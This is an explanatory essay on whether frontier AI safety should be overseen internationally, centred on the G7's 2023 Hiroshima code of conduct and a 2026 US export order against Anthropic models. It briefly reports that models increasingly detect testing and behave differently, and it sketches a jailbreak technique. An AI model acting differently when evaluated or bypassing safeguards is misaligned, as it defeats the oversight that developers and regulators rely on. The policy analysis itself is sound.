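# Should AI safety be handled internationally? The G7's Hiroshima commitments and the case for and against multilateral oversight of frontier AI

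## What overseeing frontier AI across borders means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A model is the trained program, and a system adds the parts that make it usable, such as a chat window, a content filter or permission to act on someone's computer. "General-purpose" excludes narrow models that only play chess or rank search results.

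A handful of companies build frontier models and people nearly everywhere use them, so governments have argued since 2023 about whether to oversee these models jointly. That year the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of "advanced AI systems", a somewhat wider category than frontier models. Other governments and researchers have proposed quite different arrangements, up to a treaty.

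The word "frontier" is awkward for lawmakers because the most advanced models keep changing. Some rules cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, points out that such thresholds miss gains in ability that developers can now get by using more computing power when a model answers.

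### Who builds it

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, traded first place in the autumn of 2026. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a common set of tests on the major models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Those two companies held the top five places, and Google's best model came next at 50. Within two weeks Google had released a newer model and led the same index by 60 points to 59 (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). By 3 December Anthropic was ahead again on a related scale. Meta belongs in the group on at least one measure, since it held fourth place in late November on Arena, where users vote blind between models' answers (IT之家, 2026, *AI大模型周榜*).

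China is the only other country close to the frontier, and how close depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in time. The best open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 3 December it was at a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The Chinese gap looks wider on other measures. Artificial Analysis had Kimi 12 points below the leader in October, and no Chinese model made Arena's top 20 in late November. Raschka also compares only models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

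The United States and China also lead a broader count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, a looser category than frontier models. For 2025 it credits the United States with 50, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. Companies produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models on their own, and universities produced one.

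Most countries with an interest in frontier AI therefore have no frontier developer to regulate at home. Some of them, including most of the G7, are middle powers, meaning countries that host no such developer but have enough market or political weight to influence how people use the models.

### What oversight consists of

Oversight of frontier AI consists of four activities. Developers already do some of each, so the debate is mostly about who else should take part and with what authority.

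Testing before release is the best-developed form of oversight. Evaluators run standard tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and "red teams" try to get round a model's safeguards. Companies do much of this testing themselves, but several governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

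Reporting means that a developer tells outsiders how it trained and tested a model and what risks it found. Publishing the test results in a "model card" has become common, and the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some disclosures. But Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and that the most capable models were the least transparent.

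Incident handling starts once a model is in use. Someone documents a failure or misuse and shares it with those who need to know, and the developer fixes what it can. This practice is weak, and Bengio and colleagues observe that without systematic incident reports, nobody can say with much confidence how well the other practices reduce risk.

Limits on development are the most contentious of the four. Many developers have written "if-then" commitments to take specified steps if a model acquires a particular dangerous ability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest risk level until adequate safeguards were in place, and Meta committed to stopping development at its own highest risk level. The companies themselves set these thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Bengio and colleagues found no established way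 to validate a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable before the model is released.

### Four degrees of international handling

To say that AI safety should be "handled internationally" can mean at least four things, and they ask very different amounts of a government.

1. Exchanging information: governments share what they learn about risks, and each decides alone what to do about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science of warming in this way, and its findings oblige no country to cut emissions.
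2. Agreeing common standards: governments settle on the same definition of an adequate test or report, and each applies it at home. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards that national aviation authorities then put into practice.
3. Recognising one another's checks: a regulator accepts a foreign regulator's finding in place of its own. American and European medicines agencies rely on each other's inspections of drug factories.
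4. Accepting binding limits: governments give up the right to do something, or to let their companies do it, and usually let others check. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and admit international inspectors.

Supporting the first step doesn't commit anyone to the last, although people often argue as if it did. The steps serve different purposes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) splits international work on AI into eight functions and asks which goals each one serves. It concludes that to harmonise regulation, countries need to set standards and help one another implement them, but don't need to monitor compliance or control inputs such as chips. For managing geopolitical dangers, such as governments neglecting safety to stay ahead of rivals, it finds the reverse, that monitoring and control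 of inputs are the functions that matter. A trade official who wants companies to face one rulebook instead of thirty can therefore consistently stop at common standards, while someone who mainly fears an arms race may see little use in them.

Governments may also have practical reasons to stop partway. A government might use the same red-teaming method as its neighbour but refuse to rely on the neighbour's results because it doubts the testers' skill or their independence from the company under test. It might rely on an ally's tests but reject a cap on development because a cap is only worthwhile if rivals also keep to it. A cap therefore depends on verification, the ways parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they thought the great powers could share an interest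 in the safety of advanced systems.

An arrangement is multilateral when it includes three or more states. It is universal if any state can join, and small-group if only a few can. The number of members doesn't determine how strictly an arrangement binds them, since a universal body may only exchange information while two rivals may bind themselves tightly by treaty.

### The G7, and the difference between a promise and a duty

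The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began with six members in 1975, and Canada joined a year later. China is not a member. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)* describes it as an informal bloc with no founding treaty and no staff or secretariat of its own. The country that holds the rotating presidency hosts the leaders' annual meeting. The European Union also takes part but never holds the presidency.

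It makes sense to count the EU as one jurisdiction for AI rules. France, Germany and Italy are G7 members, but the main AI law in all three is the EU's AI Act, which also applies in the 24 EU countries that are not. The seven members and the EU therefore have five sets of rules: American, British, Canadian, Japanese and European.

The G7 is not based on a treaty, so it cannot impose legal duties on anybody. Its decisions carry political weight instead. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* explains that many other countries and international organisations look to these decisions because of the members' combined economic and political power. In 2023, the G7 therefore asked AI developers for a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made the same kind of promise when they agreed to publish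 safety frameworks.

A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates legal duties between states. It applies to companies only once a government writes those duties into domestic law. National and EU laws, such as the EU's AI Act, bind companies without any treaty.

Voluntary and binding rules can overlap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. But the code sets out a way to meet obligations under the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. A code like this is easy to confuse with one that has no law behind it, because both are called codes.

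### What coordination buys and what it costs

Bengio and colleagues briefly list the arguments on both sides. They write that countries find four problems harder to deal with without strong international coordination.

Cross-border externalities are harms that AI activity in one country imposes on people in another, and that the first country has little reason to take into account. Suppose a developer releases a model with poor safeguards and criminals use it to attack hospitals abroad. The hospitals' own government may have no authority over the developer, and the people harmed don't vote in the developer's country. Reliance on a few models makes this worse, because a flaw in one model can affect every application built on it, in any country.

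Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. Uneven capacity means that some governments can examine a frontier model but many cannot. The last problem is a lack of interoperability. Rules are interoperable when they fit together well enough for one set of evidence to satisfy several regulators. Incompatible national standards can split the market or make safety measures less effective.

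The drawbacks are just as concrete. Coordination constrains national sovereignty. It also reduces experimentation, because if every country follows the same rule, none can show that a different one works better. That is a serious loss when there is so little evidence about which safety practices work. Governments with different priorities and values also negotiate slowly. Bengio and colleagues remark elsewhere that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years. A treaty among rivals is unlikely to be quicker. Common rules also leave countries less room to adapt regulation to their own culture, economy and institutions.

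Bengio and colleagues do not say which list outweighs the other in practice. Their assessment makes no policy recommendations and leaves open whether, where and in what form coordination is needed. The lists are more useful when set against the four degrees. Exchanging information helps somewhat with uneven capacity and requires countries to give up very little sovereignty, but it does nothing to stop a company moving to a laxer country. Common standards and mutual recognition directly address incompatible rules, and their main drawback is that they leave less room for experimentation. Arbitrage is the hardest problem to solve because it ends only when the stricter rule holds everywhere a developer might plausibly go. That points towards binding limits, which require the greatest loss of sovereignty and the slowest talks.

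### Five views, and two questions of fact

People who have studied these trade-offs hold five different views on how to oversee frontier AI. Some would start with a group of democracies, which already trust one another enough to agree on rules that other countries might later adopt. Some want to include every country, because the whole world bears the risks and only a few countries build the models. Some would put science and testing first, arguing that governments cannot sensibly regulate dangers they cannot yet measure. Some want a binding agreement between rival powers, above all the United States and China, since neither will hold back while it suspects the other is not doing the same. And some would have national governments act first, because only they can pass and enforce laws soon.

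This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about two questions of fact. The first is whether national rules can contain risks that cross borders. Ho and colleagues doubted it because people can use AI products from abroad, and accidents and misuse abroad have effects at home, so a country's own rules may fail to manage the risks even within its territory. If they are wrong, most of the case for more demanding forms of coordination fails. The second question is whether voluntary commitments change what developers do. If they do, an informal club like the G7 can achieve a good deal without a treaty. Otherwise, its code of conduct mostly records what companies had already decided to do.

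## What the G7 agreed in 2023

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on common advice for AI developers. It developed this advice in six documents over a little more than seven months, from a ministers' meeting at the end of April to a leaders' statement on 6 December. The work is called the Hiroshima AI Process, after the city that hosted that year's leaders' summit. Its best-known product is the Code of Conduct of 30 October, a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

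### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

By the count in Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025), the G7 made 24 promises about AI in the documents of its 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, but only two over the next four years. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject back. At the time of the Hiroshima summit, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that text and image generators had caused alarm and lawsuits as well as delight, and that governments were under pressure to move quickly. The same week, OpenAI's chief executive told American lawmakers that regulating AI was essential.

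The digital and technology ministers met first, on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, Japan. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) covers AI after data flows, undersea cables and internet shutdowns. The ministers planned further talks on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They hoped for help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies that had issued its own AI principles in 2019, and from the Global Partnership on AI, whose launch the G7 had supported in 2020. The ministers stressed that different countries' AI rules should be interoperable, but added that the "policy instruments" for reaching their common goal "may vary across G7 members". The leaders' communiqué in May, the ministers' statement of 1 December and the leaders' statement of 6 December repeated that reservation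 almost word for word.

Three weeks after Takasaki, the leaders turned the planned talks into a formal process. In their communiqué of 20 May, they wrote that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" (digital paragraphs reproduced in *Ｇ７広島サミット*, Cabinet Office of Japan, 2023). They told their ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The suggested topics were governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, much the same as in April. Neither list included weapons, cyberattacks or models that copy themselves. AI was also a small part of the summit, accounting for six of its 653 commitments by Kirton's count.

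In April, the G7 ministers encouraged technical standards developed through "private sector-led" processes. In May, the leaders dropped those words and wrote that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the EU, which was then writing a law on AI.

### A voluntary code while the law caught up

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it was still going through the EU's legislative process in mid-2023. Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that Japan and the United States had taken a more hands-off approach for the sake of economic growth. The G7 was unlikely to agree on a common law, and the EU was not going to give up its own.

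A meeting between the EU and the United States in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, eleven days after the communiqué, produced a way round this. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, proposed a voluntary code that companies could sign at once. Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that she expected the EU's law to have no effect for another two or three years "in the best possible case", even if it was settled by the end of the year. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said more generally that there is almost always a gap between the arrival of a technology and the laws about it, and that voluntary codes could help to fill it. Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that the EU and the United States planned to put the code before the G7's leaders as a joint proposal.

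The companies in Luleå were in favour. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought everyone would move faster if the work was voluntary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that nobody really knows what an AI system can do until millions of people are using it, so standards for evaluating models had to come before effective regulation. Unlike Vestager's argument, Amodei's would still apply once the AI Act was in force, because a law doesn't help regulators much if they don't yet know how to measure a danger.

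The EU accepted voluntary rules for the time being, and the United States and Japan accepted a code that did not commit them to legislation. Věra Jourová, a senior European Commission official, said in October that the code would be a bridge until regulation was in place. The Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes it as an international complement to the AI Act's binding rules.

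Both the European camp and the rest of the G7 were divided over regulation. In late 2023 three of the G7's European members, France, Germany and Italy, were resisting binding EU rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they wanted a code of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. The EU's negotiators hoped to settle the matter on 6 December, the day the G7 leaders gave the Hiroshima framework their final endorsement. Among the other members, ITPro's *G7 outlines "innovation friendly" AI code of conduct* (2023) contrasts President Biden's executive order on AI, released at the same time as the code, with a speech a few days earlier in which Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, ruled out a "rush to regulate".

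### From ten draft principles to a four-part framework

On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten draft principles for developers and promised to build a code of conduct on them. By 30 October they had added an eleventh, covering training data, personal data and intellectual property, which they had left open in September. Some edits to the other ten made them more demanding. The first principle covered safety measures before release in the draft, but covers the whole life of a system in the final version. Developers should now report incidents as well as share information. Other edits loosened the text. Developers are now asked for methods of marking AI-generated content only "where technically feasible", and "alignment with" recognised technical standards became adoption of them "where appropriate".

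The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the principles and the code on 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and told their ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year. On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four parts:

1. An OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI.
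2. Guiding Principles for all AI actors.
3. The Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI systems.
4. Joint projects, which the ministers called "project-based cooperation".

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* was background for the negotiators. It draws on a questionnaire to the G7 members and describes the situation in the first half of 2023. The projects were modest. The ministers hoped they would help to evaluate ways to trace where content came from and label what AI had made. The ministers also listed an EU-US arrangement on AI research and an American, British and Canadian partnership on AI for development. None of the listed projects was about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

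The Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct share the same 11 headings but differ in audience and detail. The code is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and it gives up to about a page of specifics under each heading. The principles published on 1 December are mostly just the headings, and they apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses such systems. That includes a hospital that buys a diagnostic chatbot. The hospital can watch for misuse and protect patients' data, but it can't secure the model's weights, and the ministers accepted that only developers can apply some of the principles. They also added a twelfth principle, that everyone should promote trustworthy and responsible use by improving their own and other people's understanding of AI and sharing information about new risks.

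The ministers attached a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They intended to win support from other governments, press more developers to sign up, propose monitoring tools and launch a website listing the organisations that had committed themselves. The leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan on 6 December. The G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023) covers AI on the ninth of its ten pages, most of which deal with Ukraine, the Middle East, China and the economy.

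### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. In plain words, developers should do the following:

1. Look for risks and reduce them at every stage, and especially before release. This means testing by their own staff and by independent outsiders, red-teaming included, and keeping records that let someone trace the data and decisions behind a system.
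2. Keep watching after release for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and deal with them. The G7 suggests prizes or "bounties" for outsiders who report flaws.
3. Publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with the system's abilities and limits, the uses it does and doesn't suit, and the results of evaluations and red-teaming.
4. Share information about dangers and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers, including attempts to get round safeguards.
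5. Write, publish and follow policies for managing risk and protecting privacy, keep them up to date, and train staff in them.
6. Protect model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against hackers, intruders and the organisation's own insiders.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, which are hidden marks that software can detect. The mark should identify the model or service and need not identify the user.
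8. Give priority to research on reducing risks, and invest in tools that do so.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with the world's biggest problems, such as climate change, health and education.
10. Contribute to international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and safeguard personal data and intellectual property, including copyright.

Actions 1 to 6 resemble the testing, reporting and incident handling that make up most oversight of frontier AI. Action 9, which is for companies to build useful things, has little to do with safety.

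The specific dangers are all under action 1. Developers should pay attention to seven:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- harm to health or safety, including through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
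- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

This list of dangers more likely came from the United States than from what G7 members had told the OECD in a survey a few months earlier. Canada's privacy commissioner told members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that disinformation came first in that survey, followed by copyright, privacy and bias, in that order. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out voluntary commitments several US companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, lists nearly the same dangers as the G7 in nearly the same words. Both texts put "self-replicate" in quotation marks and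 include the point that cyber abilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, democratic values and the chain reaction.

Some of the G7 code's wording is weaker than that of the American companies' earlier commitments. The companies had promised to give "significant attention" to the dangers on their list, while organisations under the code "devote attention" to theirs "as appropriate". The companies had also committed to advancing research, whereas the G7 wrote that organisations "should also endeavor to advance" it.

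### Who is called on, and who is bound

In the October texts, the leaders "call on" organisations that develop advanced AI systems to commit to applying the code, and in the code itself they "call on" organisations to follow the actions. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse the code. It commits only the organisations that do, and their commitment is voluntary. A few passages in the code use the phrase "organizations commit to", as if they already had, probably because the wording was left over from the American commitments, which companies had made.

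Most of the other verbs are "should" and "are encouraged to". The code uses "must" only once, to say that states must abide by their existing obligations under human rights law. Under action 11, organisations "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks", though the law already requires them to. The nearest thing to a prohibition is in the preamble, which says organisations should not build or release systems in ways that help terrorists or criminals, weaken democratic values, or seriously endanger people's safety, security or human rights. The G7 calls such uses "not acceptable" but attaches no consequence to them.

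Governments also promised to keep the texts under review and to develop proposals for monitoring tools "to help organizations stay accountable". These are political undertakings between members of a group that has no treaty.

A clause on implementation made the compromise possible. In September the ministers had written that jurisdictions might follow the principles through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination. The October code shortened this to a sentence saying that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". Read literally, the clause lets governments choose how to implement the actions, but not whether to. It sets no minimum, however, so a government can comply by writing all 11 actions into law or just by sending companies a link to the code.

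Several things that a stricter agreement would need are absent:

- Capability thresholds. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", which the G7 does not define further. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, think the looseness was probably deliberate, to leave room for technical change, but they point out that nobody can tell which criteria should decide what counts, whether computing power, data or something else. There is also no level of danger at which a developer should stop. Under action 3 developers should publish the red-teaming they did to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", and the G7 set no pass mark.
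- Inspection. Developers should use independent testers, but they pick the testers, and no government gains a right to examine a model.
- Penalties. A developer that ignores the code, or endorses it and then ignores it, faces none under the agreement.
- Deadlines. The leaders gave their ministers until the end of 2023 to finish the framework. They gave developers no dates at all.
- A body with authority. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI advise and run projects. Neither can rule that a developer has fallen short.

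Habuka and Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars at Japanese universities, class the code as soft law, meaning guidance that courts don't enforce directly but that can still have practical effects. Parties to a contract can refer to it, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent might take it into account. Companies may follow it because they expect similar regulation, and a legislature can copy it into a statute. In each case, the legal force would come from a country's own courts, contracts or laws. The two scholars conclude that the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use for now, and propose a glossary, a standard format for transparency reports and a clearer method of classifying risks.

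### Following action 1 through

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is unusually good at programming. Under action 1, the developer should have its own staff and independent outsiders test the model in a secure environment at several points before release. Offensive cyber ability is on the list of dangers, so the testers should check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software.

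Suppose testers discover that a model can break into the kind of computer system that hospitals use. Under action 1, the developer should then reduce the danger so that the model does not pose "unreasonable risks", perhaps by training it to refuse such requests or by limiting who can use it, and should document what it did. The G7 did not say what makes a risk unreasonable. A developer that tests thoroughly, adds some safeguards, judges the remaining risk reasonable and goes ahead has therefore followed action 1 as written, even if others disagree with its judgment.

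G7 governments have no task under action 1. They don't approve the release, and they see the test results only if the developer publishes them under action 3 or shares them with the authorities "as appropriate" under action 4. In the preamble, the governments agreed to call on developers to follow the code and to help work out monitoring tools, while they develop "more enduring" rules at home. The EU can do that by making tests compulsory, and Japan can do it with guidance. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe how Japan did so in April 2024, when several ministries built the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems into voluntary AI guidelines for business.

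The OECD's role in 2023 was to be consulted about the monitoring tools. In 2024 it turned the actions into questions, an early version of the Reporting Framework it has run since February 2025. In the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the first question under action 1 is how an organisation identifies the listed risks, including before deployment. The second is how it defines or classifies different types of risk, such as "unreasonable risks". The G7 had not defined that term, and the OECD in effect left developers to define it. Our hypothetical company would describe its own standard and then report how it had met it.

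### How far the agreement was international

The G7 gave several reasons for acting together. In May the leaders were worried about "gaps and fragmentation" in how the world governs technology, and all year they wanted their members' rules to be interoperable. In September the ministers called a code for developers one of the most urgent priorities "for global society", because the technology was improving so fast. They also hoped to spread the benefits to developing countries. On 1 December they added a political reason, saying the framework showed that democracies could "act quickly to lead the way". *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes generative AI as an important issue "for the entire international community".

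The G7 made little use of two of the strongest general arguments for international oversight: that one country's lax rules can expose people in another, and that developers may move to wherever the rules are weakest. It touched on the first only in references to foreign disinformation and did not raise the second. The G7 described the chain reaction in its list of dangers at the scale of a city, an industry or a community, with no mention of borders. In the main digital paragraph of the May communiqué, the leaders wrote only once that problems "should be addressed at the global level", and they were referring to the metaverse.

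In September 2023, the G7 ministers shared "the recognition" that promoting responsible advanced AI requires guardrails and "international cooperation with like-minded partners". This is the best textual support for the claim that the G7 agreed to treat AI safety internationally. It is a clear statement that national action isn't enough, but it covers only like-minded partners and doesn't specify what the cooperation should consist of.

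Of the four degrees of international handling, the G7 agreed to the first, exchanging information, and went about halfway to common standards. All the members recommend the same 11 actions, but they did not settle on a common test, reporting format or definition of the systems concerned. They did not agree to recognise one another's checks, although interoperability was a stated aim from April to December. They accepted no binding limits. The G7 therefore agreed on international guidance for developers but did not set up international oversight, because every decision about whether a model is safe enough stayed with the developer or with any national authority that chose to step in.

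Schildkraut and Millar (2024), lawyers at Arnold & Porter, noticed the gap early and called their article on what the code meant for companies *The Illusion of International Consensus*. Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more hopeful. They found that the code overlaps heavily with what the G7 members were already doing or planning, and they see that as a good base for bringing the members' laws closer together. The overlap also means that no member had to change course to agree, which helps explain how governments with such different ideas about regulation finished in seven months.

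## The case for starting with a group of democracies

The G7 went from a first ministers' meeting to a finished framework in just over seven months, and people who want democracies to go first see that speed as evidence for their approach. They argue that somebody has to write the first version of any common rules, and that a small group of governments used to working together will do it sooner, and probably better, than a large one. Few of them think seven countries should govern AI for everyone.

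### The argument at its strongest

The G7's main advantage is that the United States belongs to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so only the US government can bind all three at home. The G7 gives that government a regular occasion to negotiate with the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, where the companies have many of their best customers. If the United States and these four jurisdictions all asked for the same tests and reports, a developer would gain nothing by moving from one to another and would lose a lot of revenue by leaving all five.

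Similar legal systems should also make it easier for regulators to rely on one another's work. A regulator that accepts a foreign test result has to trust that the testers were competent, that the company couldn't pressure them, and that a court would deal with any fraud. The members' AI policies were already similar when they agreed on the Code of Conduct, which also helps. At the G7's 2026 summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave AI executives a broader reason for close ties. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

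In an October 2026 statement, France, which held the G7 presidency, stressed the group's "unique role" as a forum where like-minded countries can coordinate on the security of frontier models (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). A call among seven governments and the EU is also much easier to arrange than a negotiation among nearly 200.

Japan is trying to widen the group's reach. In October 2026 its communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, described the Hiroshima AI Process as a common foundation for AI governance in the international community and offered to spread the G7's values through a larger circle of supporting countries. The OECD's AI principles are a good precedent. The OECD adopted them in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. This shows that principles written by one group of countries can win support well outside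 it. But these principles were broad and non-binding, so they are better evidence that shared vocabulary can spread than that strict limits can.

### More members, less about risk

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 members. By August 2026 it included 69 countries and the EU. A separate Partners' Community of companies and other organisations, which supports the Friends Group's work, had 52 members by October 2026. By Japan's count, the number of organisations responding to the OECD's Reporting Framework rose from 19 in the first round to 31 in the second.

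The Friends Group is the best evidence that a small group can expand, but membership requires very little. 春夏冬 describes it as a voluntary framework for countries that support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process. A government can join without passing a law, setting up a testing body or asking anything of developers. The same article points out that adding members does not by itself increase reporting.

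As more countries joined, the G7's own attention moved from the dangers of AI to its use. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 was still developing the Reporting Framework, alongside a hub to support AI in Africa. The leaders' statement at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, *AI for Prosperity*, was mostly about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI, and about the energy it needs. By then the US government was openly hostile to global AI rules, while every member could support adoption.

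The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, made "secure" AI their first priority and adoption by small and medium-sized firms their second. Most of their practical products supported adoption: a self-assessment tool for small firms, a training hub, and a shared vocabulary for describing how open a model is. The remaining priorities were energy and resources, and protecting children online.

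The G7's wording on risk had changed too, from "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in 2023 to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI in 2026. In the 2026 passages on AI risk, the ministers did not use the word "safety". They mentioned design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They left out models that copy themselves or train other models, which the 2023 code had listed, and called for a "pro-innovation approach" to the remaining risks.

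They did continue the Hiroshima process. They praised the revised Reporting Framework and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion and an Action Plan for the process, published in March 2026. They also promised to start discussions, involving members of an international network of government testing bodies, on making different countries' risk assessments easier to compare. That would be a step towards common standards, though they committed only to discussing it.

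### The June 2026 access order

Two weeks later the US government cut its allies off from two of the world's most capable models: Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already on general release, and Mythos 5, which is especially good at finding flaws in software.

Reuters described the order as President Trump telling Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also describes a directive to suspend all their access. The legal instrument, a letter of 12 June from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had slightly different terms. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any country, or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

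Legally, this was a licence requirement, so the Commerce Department could have approved individual exports. Until it did, the effect was the same as a ban. The requirement covered every country, so it treated Canada and China alike. It also covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so on this point the letter was narrower than the company's summary of it.

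Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking each person's status would have been slow. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

The reason for the order is less clear. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg wrote that he had given no basis for the restrictions. The two reports can both be right, because Lutnick could have named a risk without giving evidence of it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found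 the choice of rule odd because the regulation Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while his letter applied to the whole world.

Anthropic believed the real trigger was a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. The government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would more or less stop releases of new frontier models. But it accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, as long as it used a transparent process set out in statute.

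Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that account, but the government did little to show that its own process had been thorough. Six days after the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked the department for its legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

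### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The G7's leaders met at Evian, in France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. The meeting was close to an ideal test of the case for a small group, because it included the government that had imposed the restriction, several of the governments it had cut off and, for a working lunch on the last day, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A universal body could not have assembled those people within five days.

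In a modest joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models.

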